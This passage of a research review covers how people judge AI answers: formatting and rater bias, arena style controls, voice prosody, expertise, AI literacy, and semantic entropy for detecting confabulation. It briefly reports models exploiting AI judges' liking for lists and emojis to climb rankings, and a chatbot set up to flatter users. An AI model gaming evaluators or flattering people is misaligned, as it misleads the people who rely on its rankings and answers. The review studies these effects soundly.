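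Readers may check an AI system's answers better when they can see the evidence without clicking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation. People with the three paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the details about as accurately. People with the explanation were also fast, but they accepted more wrong details. For complex details, the full article may still work better.

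### Formatting and human readers

Chatbots commonly format answers with headings, bullet points and bold text, using a simple code called Markdown. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) attributes the habit partly to training data full of Markdown and partly to human raters who prefer organised text. When Freeburg asked 12 models for essays in plain prose, 11 dropped the formatting completely and the other nearly did. Formatting also differs enough between companies that *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the traits that help a classifier tell models apart. Headings and bullet points therefore reflect a model's training and instructions, and give readers little reason to think an answer is more likely to be right.

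In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared answers with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer each went through 30 pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. One chose the formatted version 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%.

| Judge | Chose the formatted version |
|---|---|
| Two people, on average | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
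| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true preference could be anywhere from none to almost as strong as Llama's. The two readers also agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. The test gives good evidence that the Gemini models favor formatting more than these two readers did, but very little evidence about readers in general.

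AI judges' preferences still affect what people read, because developers use these judges to compare and train models. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can exploit biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis to climb popular rankings. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves. A developer who trusted these judges could end up with heavily formatted answers that readers didn't ask for.

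Much larger samples of human preferences come from arenas, websites that show a user two anonymous answers and ask which is better. The raw votes can't show what formatting contributes, since a model that uses many headings may also be a better model. In 2024, LMSYS, the group behind the website Chatbot Arena, began to estimate the two influences together:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\sum_k\gamma_k\,(x_{Ak}-x_{Bk})$$

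Here β is the strength of each model, x is the amount of a feature k in its answer, and γ is how much that feature helps to win votes. The features were length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. If two equally strong models wrote answers whose style differences added up to 0.2, the better-styled answer would win 55% of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Chatbot Arena later added emojis and emotional tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

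*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to formatting, length and language together, using about 137,000 votes on French answers from 116 models. The votes come from an arena that the French government supports. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning, which suggests that formatting is only part of what makes an answer attractive.

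People and AI judges also seem to respond differently to some features. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared human votes on Chatbot Arena with the verdicts of seven AI judges. All seven differed significantly from the voters in their response to length and bold text, but none did so for headings or lists.

None of the arena analyses can prove that bold text wins votes. A model that uses bold well may also choose better points to emphasise, and counting bold passages doesn't measure that. Chatbot Arena's operators acknowledge in *sentiment control* that their analysis is observational and may miss such factors.

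### Preferring an answer and believing it

Votes are also weak evidence of whether readers believe an answer is correct. Someone may choose the answer with headings because it seems more likely to be right, or because it is easier to skim. In Soumik's pairs, both answers had the same content, so a reader could prefer the formatted one and still think both were equally likely to be correct. Arena voters compare answers with different content, but they vote only on which answer is better.

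Li and Aral measured something close to belief and found that coloured highlighting could change it. But they had told participants what the colours meant. Bold text has no agreed meaning, so a reader could take it as emphasis, a summary or a sign that the writer is sure.

How much people like a format is also a poor guide to how well they judge answers in it. In Lim and colleagues' study of reasoning layouts, the layout participants liked most was among the worst for helping them find planted errors.

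## Confidence heard in a synthetic voice

Spoken answers have no direct counterpart to links and bold text, but a voice adds cues of its own, including melody, rhythm and loudness, which linguists together call prosody. Most experiments on prosody and confidence used recordings of human speakers, and several of the experiments with synthetic speech predate the voices of current assistants.

### What makes a voice sound sure

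According to the literature review in *From Delays to Densities* (2024), listeners think a speaker is more confident when the speech is faster, louder and lower in pitch, has few, short pauses, and ends with a falling pitch. Fillers such as "um" and "uh" make a speaker seem less sure. Speakers who actually are confident do tend to talk faster and louder and to pause less, but studies disagree about whether their pitch is lower or higher.

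Researchers study these signs in several ways, and *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, a 2021 review, describes some of them. Researchers can ask people to speak as if they were sure or unsure, but then speed, pitch and loudness all change together. They can also record people answering real questions and ask them how sure they were, which shows what doubt sounds like but not which features listeners notice. To separate the features, they can edit a recording to change one feature while keeping the words and speaker the same.

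Even a human voice is a weak guide to how sure the speaker is. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) had speakers rate their own certainty and listeners rate how certain the speakers sounded. The two ratings often differed. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, the strongest correlation between any vocal feature and a witness's stated confidence was .25, so that feature accounted for about 6% of the variation in confidence. The true link may be stronger, because witnesses were at least 80% confident in three quarters of their statements, which left little variation to explain.

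### The shared sound of certainty and honesty

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, tested which sounds listeners associate with certainty. They recorded made-up words, so that meaning couldn't influence the listeners, and used software to vary the pitch, loudness and speed at random within each word. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of recordings, each with two versions of the same word in the same voice. In one session they chose the version that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the version that sounded more dishonest.

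The researchers used a method called reverse correlation. They compared the versions each listener chose with those the listener rejected, measuring pitch and loudness at 12 points within the word and duration at five. Because the variations were random, any consistent difference shows what the listener was responding to.

Words sounded more certain when they began loudly, were fast and fell in pitch towards the end. Steadier pitch also made them sound more certain, but average pitch made no reliable difference. The pattern for honesty was almost identical. Listeners judged the same version to be both more certain and more honest in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This agreement is stronger than it appears, because listeners who unknowingly heard the same pair twice repeated their choice only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty.

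Goupil and colleagues then applied these patterns to recordings. They told 20 new listeners that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty. Of the listeners, 17 reliably rated the sure-sounding versions as more certain, and none did the reverse. English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French gave similar ratings, so the effect doesn't depend on knowing French.

The researchers told another 20 people that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of them thought the doubtful-sounding speakers were lying, seven thought the sure-sounding ones were, and five showed no clear tendency. Almost everyone therefore hears a sure voice as sure, but whether they think the speaker is honest depends on what they think the speaker wants. Someone who believes a company designed its assistant to sound sure might discount its tone in the same way.

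Listeners couldn't describe most of the cues they used. When asked how someone who is certain speaks, they disagreed about speed and intonation, even though both had affected their judgements. They did agree on low average pitch, but it had not affected their judgements. In a memory test that never mentioned tone, people remembered made-up words slightly better when the delivery sounded doubtful or dishonest. Doubt in a voice seems to draw attention, so listeners get no such prompt to be careful from a voice that never sounds doubtful.

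### The same words in a confident or doubtful voice

Made-up words can't be true or false, so other experiments are needed to show whether tone affects belief. Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell, at McGill University, collected more than 3,600 recordings of six actors or public speakers making statements in a confident, fairly confident, unconfident or neutral voice. To help them find the right tone, the speakers began with phrases such as "I'm confident" or "Perhaps", which the researchers could cut out afterwards.

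Sixty listeners rated how confident the speakers sounded. The average ratings were 2.3 for the unconfident voice, 3.5 for the fairly confident one, 4.0 for the neutral one and 4.5 for the confident one. The neutral voice was rated more than three quarters of the way from unconfident to confident. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in writing, where people relied on plain answers almost as much as on emphatic ones.

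In *To believe or not to believe?* (Jiang, Gossack-Keenan and Pell, 2020), English-speaking Canadians heard short statements they could not check, such as "She has access to the building", and rated on a five-point scale how much they believed the speaker. When the speaker had a Canadian accent, ratings were 2.1 points higher for a confident voice than for a doubtful one. The difference was about 1.4 points for Australian speakers and 1.5 for French-speaking Quebeckers.

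These effects are very large, probably because listeners had only the voice to judge by. The speakers were also acting, and each listener heard the same statements in both tones, which made the contrast obvious. Tone should have less effect on someone who asks an assistant about a familiar topic and hears only one version of the answer.

Whether confident delivery makes a message more persuasive can depend on how strong its arguments are. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, edited a recorded argument for a tax on junk food so that the pitch at the end of 12 of its 22 sentences either fell or rose. In three experiments, a falling pitch made the speaker sound more confident. It also led people to think harder about the message, which increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones.

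The recordings left it unclear whether the issue would affect listeners personally, so people had only moderate reason to pay attention. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers either encouraged or discouraged close attention. Falling pitch made the message more persuasive in both cases, but when attention was low, listeners used it as a shortcut, and it didn't change what they thought of the arguments. Someone who asks a smart speaker a question while cooking may be paying similarly little attention.

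Noticing that a speaker is trying to sound convincing may not stop listeners from being persuaded. In the four experiments in *Voice Persuades* (2019), speakers who used their voices to persuade succeeded even when listeners detected the attempt, because the speakers seemed more confident without seeming less sincere.

### Hesitation in synthetic speech

Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, tested whether the same cues work in a synthetic voice. They trained a speech synthesiser on 25 unscripted monologues by one Irish speaker, labelling each stretch of speech with its measured speed and average pitch. They could then generate new sentences at a chosen speed and pitch, roughly within the speaker's natural range, without the distortion caused by stretching or pitch-shifting a finished recording.

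Thirty-four listeners rated each of 216 synthetic voice recordings on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident". The recordings covered eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", each generated at three speeds and three pitches, with no filler, an "uh" at the start or an "uh" in the middle.

Fillers had the strongest effect, making the voice sound less confident, especially in the middle of a sentence. Faster speech and lower pitch made it sound more confident, and the effects roughly added up. Fast, low recordings with no filler sounded most confident, and slow, high ones with an "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. Lower average pitch hadn't mattered in Goupil's experiment. The results may differ because Kirkland's sentences also varied in whether their pitch rose at the end, which the researchers didn't control.

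Every sentence began with "I think", which marks some doubt, so the experiment doesn't show how confident a plain factual answer would sound. It also measured how confident the voice seemed but not whether listeners believed it.

A silence before an answer, like a filler, seems to make a synthetic voice sound less certain. Kirkland and colleagues describe an older test of one-word synthesised German utterances, in which a longer silence, an initial filler and a rising pitch each made the voice sound less certain. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a research survey, likewise reports a 2013 experiment in which delays combined with fillers made a system seem less certain of its answers. In text chat, by contrast, users often take a delay as a sign of effort. A pause may suggest doubt more strongly in speech because people expect quick replies in conversation.

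These older tests used short utterances, so their results may not apply to a modern assistant that gives long answers. A listener may also mistake a pause before the answer for doubt when a slow connection caused it.

### Trust in AI voices

Giving a system a voice can raise trust in it. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment in which people "drove" an autonomous vehicle and trusted it more when it was named Iris and spoke in a recorded human voice. In another, people trusted an avatar more with a synthetic voice than without one. Neither result shows that listeners thought the systems were more certain.

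A more recent experiment varied how confident AI speech sounded. Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025), in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, recorded people making statements about geography and trivia in confident and doubtful tones, then cloned the voices with Huawei's assistant Xiaoyi. Forty Mandarin speakers rated each of 320 recordings on 16 qualities, using seven-point scales. They rated the human voices as more trustworthy than the clones, by 0.60 standard deviations, and more confident, by 0.45.

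Listeners rated voices that sounded more confident as more trustworthy. For each standard deviation increase in rated confidence, rated trustworthiness rose by 1.05 points for the clones and 0.97 for the human voices. The researchers conclude that a confident tone helps AI voices slightly more than human ones. But this analysis used listeners' ratings of confidence, not the tone the speakers were asked to use. A listener who liked a voice may have rated it highly on everything, which would also link the two ratings. The trustworthiness ratings also apply to the speaker, and a listener can find a speaker trustworthy while doubting a particular fact.

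Listeners sometimes rate synthetic voices as more trustworthy than human ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, generic AI voices scored higher than human voices for trustworthiness (57.9 against 53.8) and dominance (58.1 against 40.4). Clones of particular people's voices were not reliably rated more trustworthy than human voices. The two experiments used different voices and technology, so whether an AI voice has an advantage probably depends on the voice. Findings on pitch are also mixed, and the systematic review *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* calls the results for voice assistants in customer service inconclusive.

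Whether listeners believe a voice is human can matter more than how it sounds. Fan and Liu, in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, played emotional messages to 53 people in China, telling about half that every clip was human and the others that every clip was AI-generated. Both groups actually heard a mixture. People who thought the speakers were human trusted them 1.16 points more on a seven-point scale and were more willing to follow their advice. This difference is much larger than the effect of an AI label on news headlines, perhaps because the clips included personal advice and requests for donations, where sincerity matters. The experiment varied emotion, not confidence, so it can't show whether people who know a voice is artificial pay less attention to how sure it sounds.

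### What changes when an answer is spoken

A person reading out the name of the English village Happisburgh, pronounced "Haze-bruh", may hesitate. A basic speech synthesiser says the word, correctly or not, in its usual voice. It receives only the finished text, with no information about how likely the answer is to be right, so its delivery can't vary with the confidence of the model that wrote the text. A model that generates speech directly could sound less sure when it is less likely to be right, but nothing guarantees that it will.

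A confident tone, like the absence of a hedge, is evidence that an answer is right only if it is less common on wrong answers than on right ones. If an assistant sounds equally sure every time, its tone should not change a listener's estimate of whether an answer is right, and someone who interprets that tone as they would a person's will be too confident in the answer.

A steady voice may also weaken hedges in the text, because an assistant that reads "perhaps" in the tone it uses for everything else expresses doubt only through its words. Jiang and Pell recorded listeners' brain activity when a speaker's words and tone conflicted. "Maybe" followed by a confident voice produced a different response from "I'm confident" followed by an unconfident one, and the researchers linked the first response to working out a speaker's hidden intention. Brain responses don't show whether listeners believe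 the words or the tone, so it is unclear how much a steady voice weakens a hedge.

Speech is also harder to check than text. A reader who suspects a contradiction can reread both sentences, but a listener has to remember them. Most of Kim's participants accepted wrong answers with contradictory explanations even when they could reread them, so listeners would probably miss at least as many contradictions. A spoken reply often gives one answer with no sources, so the listener has no link to open and no sign that other sources disagree.

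### Making the voice reflect the model's confidence

Kirkland and colleagues suggest that developers could use fillers to make a system sound much less certain, and pitch and speed for finer adjustments. Their listeners noticed the differences, but the researchers set the cues by hand, with no link to whether a statement was likely to be true. Tao and colleagues, whose method works on written hedges, also name intonation, pitch and hesitation as ways to convey a model's confidence. A working system would have to estimate that confidence, as methods for written wording also must, then choose a matching delivery and produce it consistently enough for listeners to learn what it means.

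Fillers would be informative only if developers used them just to signal doubt. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* describes an animated agent that said "uh" and "um" to seem more natural. If an assistant uses fillers for that reason, people may hear doubt where there is none, and they won't be able to tell which fillers do signal a doubtful answer.

Developers may also have a commercial reason to avoid hesitant voices. In the 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues, speakers who sounded doubtful also seemed less competent, educated and intelligent. A company that asked users which voice they preferred for its assistant would probably choose one that always sounds sure.

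## Expertise, AI literacy and experience

Confident wording or a long answer probably doesn't sway everyone equally, because people differ in their knowledge of the subject, their understanding of language models and their experience with chatbots. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that they have 28 days to file a legal appeal. A lawyer who knows the rule can check the figure from memory. Someone who understands how language models work but doesn't know the rule should realise that a model would write "28 days" just as fluently if it were guessing, and so give less weight to the answer's confident style. Someone who has used chatbots for years may have learned that they often get deadlines wrong.

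Subject knowledge should improve discrimination most, since it lets people tell right answers from wrong ones written in the same style. Giving less weight to style lowers the estimate for every polished answer, so it mainly improves calibration. Experience can improve both if people learn which kinds of questions the model gets wrong, but it can improve only calibration if they learn just the overall error rate.

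Most of the evidence comes from comparing groups that already differ in knowledge. Experts also tend to differ from novices in age, education and self-confidence, so these comparisons can't by themselves show that knowledge caused a difference in judgement.

### Knowing the subject

*How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a short text how much its writer knows. One hundred people answered trivia questions on subjects such as biology and classic rock, then described related pictures. Another 160 people also answered trivia questions, then compared pairs of descriptions and chose the writer they thought had scored higher. One writer recognized Stephen King in a photograph but credited him with *Jurassic Park*, which Michael Crichton wrote.

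The judges chose correctly 65% of the time when they read one description per writer and 74% when they read twelve. They relied on detail, which was a good cue. Writers who scored above 90% on the trivia made about three times as many specific statements per description as those who scored below 50% (1.68 against 0.55), although there was no clear evidence that the high scorers used more words.

To see how judges treated false details, the researchers fitted this model to their choices:

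$$P(\text{choose A})=f\bigl(w_0+w_1(n_A-n_B)+w_2\,\theta\,(m_A-m_B)\bigr)$$

Here n is the number of specific statements a writer made, m is the number of those that were false, and θ is the share of trivia questions on the subject that the judge got right. The function f turns the total into a probability. The estimates were .32 for w₁ and −.36 for w₂, so a true statement adds .32 in the writer's favour and a false one adds .32 − .36θ. For a judge who got half the questions right, a false statement adds .14, so it still made the writer seem more knowledgeable. For a judge who got 90% right, it adds about zero.

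The better-informed judges were about right. When the researchers fitted a similar model to the writers' actual scores, a false detail was worth −.04, or almost nothing. Novices gave credit for false details because they couldn't tell they were false.

The Association for Psychological Science cites this study in its teaching column to explain why non-experts may miss a language model's errors, but the study involved no AI. Only about 14% of the writers' specific statements were false, and people who know little about a subject can usually give few details. A chatbot can give as many details for a wrong answer as for a right one, so novices' reliance on detail should mislead them more with a chatbot than it did in the study.

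*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants couldn't reliably tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers, and rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

Doctors can check more, and the clearest evidence on whether they do comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

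| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong, as we would expect if experience helps people check content. Even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The AI gave only a category, with no prose that could sound confident, so the radiologists were probably responding to its apparent track record. The review says that fluent language could make such errors more likely, but it found no study that tested this directly.

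Doctors can also dislike an AI's answer without making better diagnoses themselves. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases of rare blood disease, then tried again after seeing a model's response. They tended to rate biased responses neutrally or negatively, but their own answers often stayed the same or got worse afterward. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The analysis counted unchanged and worse answers together, which weakens the evidence of harm, because keeping a good answer is the correct reaction to bad advice.

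Experts can also underuse a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions or asked the model less useful questions, and the scores can't show which.

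Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will judge an answer correctly. Researchers still disagree about how far knowledge blocks the illusory truth effect. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the solution to a problem judged R1's answer less accurately with a long reasoning trace than without one.

### Knowing how language models work

Studies of "AI literacy" measure it in different ways. *The Decision to Verify* used people's ratings of their own familiarity with seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". Other researchers have used longer self-ratings or tests with right and wrong answers. People can overrate their knowledge, so a self-rating partly measures self-confidence.

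Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested participants' knowledge of AI in six of the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They found that people who knew less about AI were usually more eager to use it. When they asked 301 online participants to predict the result, 64% expected people with more knowledge to want AI more.

In one of the studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, algorithms and data privacy, then rated how much they would use a free chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating .05 points lower, or half a point for ten more correct answers. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. They argue that people who don't know how a program can write a poem feel awe when it does, which makes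 them want to use it.

People can want to use AI without believing its answers. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy were more interested in AI products but thought AI less capable and feared it more. In the last study, people with lower literacy were more willing to choose AI over a person for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, while people with higher literacy were more willing to do so for other tasks. Looking up a fact is probably one of those other tasks, so people who understand AI may be more willing to ask a chatbot factual questions.

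Other research links AI literacy with overconfidence. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier, simpler experiments by some of the researchers who ran the LSAT experiment on reasoning traces. In the first, 246 Americans answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, consulting ChatGPT at least once per question. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

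The researchers also asked these participants to rate their own AI literacy with a 31-item questionnaire. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more (r = .21) but didn't score higher (r = −.06). In the second experiment, they were also worse at telling which of their answers were right (r = −.21 with AUC).

In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, one of the researchers, Robin Welsch, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data don't establish this. The correlation between AI literacy and overestimation is .21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and someone who overrates their technical knowledge may well overrate their test score too, without either causing the other.

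The release also overstates how well the experiments support the idea that AI use makes people overestimate themselves. The first experiment had no comparison group of its own, while the second had one and offered participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
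| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | .62 | .61 |

People overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with and without ChatGPT, and were equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But ChatGPT users underestimated their mistakes by a larger proportion. They thought they had made about three mistakes and had made nearly seven, while the others thought they had made about six and had made about ten.

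Greater AI literacy went with less enthusiasm for AI in Tully and colleagues' study and with more overconfidence in Fernandes and colleagues' study. The studies used different measures, so these results may not conflict as they seem to. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge and asked how willing they were to use AI, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own literacy and estimate their own scores. Neither study measured whether AI-literate people give less weight to the style of an answer.

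### Using chatbots often

Experience should teach people how often an assistant is wrong, but only if they find out when it is. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants before and after a 20-question test how many of the questions the AI would solve on its own. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Some participants must have entered impossible numbers, because the estimates vary more than a 20-question test allows. Among those who scored exactly 14, whose estimates show no sign of this problem, the average estimate rose from 16.5 to 17.7. They received no feedback as they watched the AI answer the questions, and their estimates became less accurate.

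*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar drift over a longer period. Across three waves of a study on problem-solving with AI, the gap between people's perceived and actual performance widened, particularly on complex problems.

Even looking for a chatbot's faults can increase trust in it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants held 551 conversations with it on subjects of their choice and flagged any problems, but often failed to find the ones they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

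Finding no faults in a chatbot is stronger evidence that it is reliable when the user is good at finding faults. Suppose an unreliable chatbot would show a fault in one in five of a novice's conversations. The novice would then have a 64% chance of seeing no fault in two conversations, so two clean conversations should raise their confidence that the chatbot is reliable from 50% to only .5/(.5 + .5 × .64), or 61%. If a professional tester would expose a fault in four out of five conversations, the same result should raise the tester's confidence from 50% to 96%. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that participants looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, and treated a professional tone, fast replies and source citations as reasons for trust.

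Trust also rose among people who did find a problem. That seems less reasonable, though someone who expected ten faults and found one has some reason to think better of the chatbot. The ratings measured general trustworthiness, not how likely an answer was to be right. The increase is a before-and-after change, so it may reflect time spent with a helpful chatbot more than the search for faults.

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) used two weeks of diaries, followed by interviews, to study how 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week came to trust it. Their trust grew from familiarity as the AI's replies became personal, from their own ideas of how it works, and from a sense of controlling the conversation. The AI's consistently positive, persuasive language seemed to encourage some of this trust and make them less likely to remember that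 they were talking to a machine.

People who had tried a chatbot and stopped trusting it would not have qualified for the diary study. The same selection problem affects other comparisons of frequent and occasional users. Li and Aral found that frequent users and people with a college education trusted AI search more. Frequent use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more.

People who have had bad experiences with AI seem to check its answers more often. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 law students in India how often they checked AI citations against legal databases. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. The researchers suggest that students start checking after being misled. It could equally be that students who check more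 find more fabrications, since a student who never looks up a case won't discover that it doesn't exist.

The same researchers tested three assistants on 60 contract-law problems and found differences in accuracy between topics that a user would have to learn. The assistants got 80% to 100% right on the ten problems about offer and acceptance and the ten about capacity and consent. On the ten that depended on a 2018 amendment and related recent cases, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. A student who had mostly used the assistants on the basic topics would expect too few errors on the amendment.

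### Training and warnings

Unlike group comparisons, experiments that randomly assign people to training or warnings can show cause and effect. But training or a warning that only lowers trust in every answer won't help people spot the wrong ones.

Warnings seem to change opinions more easily than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied people who discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot set up to flatter them. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to apologise. Altay and Gilardi's "AI-generated" label lowered belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount.

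Training people to judge their own ability more accurately has had mixed results. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial meant to do this. Participants who had underestimated themselves became more accurate about their performance, but their reliance on the AI became less appropriate and they did worse. They may have been right to rely on the AI as they did before the tutorial.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) divided 704 people into five groups and gave some groups feedback designed to make them monitor their own thinking. The feedback reduced how much work people handed to an AI assistant, but it did not significantly improve their predictions of their scores on a final test or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People had little overconfidence to correct, since every group's average prediction was slightly too low.

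Explaining how models work has had mixed effects. In Li and Aral's experiment, an explanation of AI search left trust in its answers unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who had watched a video on how language models generate text were less likely to follow replies that contradicted themselves. The second result comes closest to showing better judgment of which answers to trust, because a contradiction is a real sign that something is wrong.

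Finding out the right answer taught participants more than anything else in these experiments. Jones and colleagues' participants learned to distrust a consistently wrong assistant when they saw the correct answer after each conversation, and hardly did so otherwise. The Association for Psychological Science column proposes a similar classroom exercise, in which students ask a chatbot two questions on settled topics and two on disputed ones, request a confidence rating for each answer, and plot the ratings against accuracy. The column reports no results. Four questions are too few to reveal where a model tends to fail, but the exercise would let students compare the chatbot's confidence with the truth, which they can rarely do in everyday use.

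## One answer hides how much a model's answers vary

Users rarely learn whether a chatbot's answer was right, but they can ask again and see whether the answer changes. Researchers call this resampling, and it often shows that a confident reply was only one of several the model could have given.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. Suppose someone asks when a small town's bridge opened, and the model has written "The bridge opened in". If it gives 1887 a probability of .5, 1889 a probability of .3 and 1878 a probability of .2, one user in five will read that the bridge opened in 1878.

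The rest of the reply has to fit what the model has already written, so this user may also read about the crowds at the 1878 ceremony. The user can't tell from the text that most other users got a different year. By contrast, a careful reader could notice the contradictions that Kim and colleagues found, because they appeared within single explanations.

*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) lists several other sources of variation in commercial chatbots' answers, including web searches that return different pages, requests that go to different models, and experiments that providers run on their users.

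Much of the variation is only in the wording. In *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model asked to name a Greek god or goddess chose Zeus at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 and changed only the phrasing.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy ignores such differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it on the models of that time in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method has three steps.

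1. Sample: the model answers the same question ten times.
2. Group by meaning: a second model compares the replies, and two replies go into the same group only if each implies the other. In answer to a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
3. Compute: the researcher calculates the entropy of the groups, a number that grows as the replies spread over more meanings.

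In the simpler version, which needs no token probabilities, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. Suppose ten replies about the bridge divide in the same proportions as the probabilities above.

| Meaning | Replies | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1887 | 5 | .5 | .35 |
| It opened in 1889 | 3 | .3 | .36 |
| It opened in 1878 | 2 | .2 | .32 |
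| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.03 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten replies gave the same year and 2.30 if each gave a different year. If every wording counted as a separate answer, ten differently worded replies would also have an entropy of 2.30, even if they all said 1887.

Asking only twice is much less informative. With these shares, about 38% of people who asked twice would get the same year both times (.5² + .3² + .2² = .38).

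Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Few patients would notice the difference even if they saw both replies. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of .79, compared with .69 for a similar measure based on wording and .70 for a version of pTrue.

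The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. Asked when BSkyB's digital television service launched, one model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes 1998. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put these answers in separate groups and treated a correct answer as doubtful.

Long answers are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. For biographies of 21 little-known people, the researchers split GPT-4's text into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true, but it multiplies the number of requests. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical method for estimating semantic entropy with much less computation.

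### How much current systems vary

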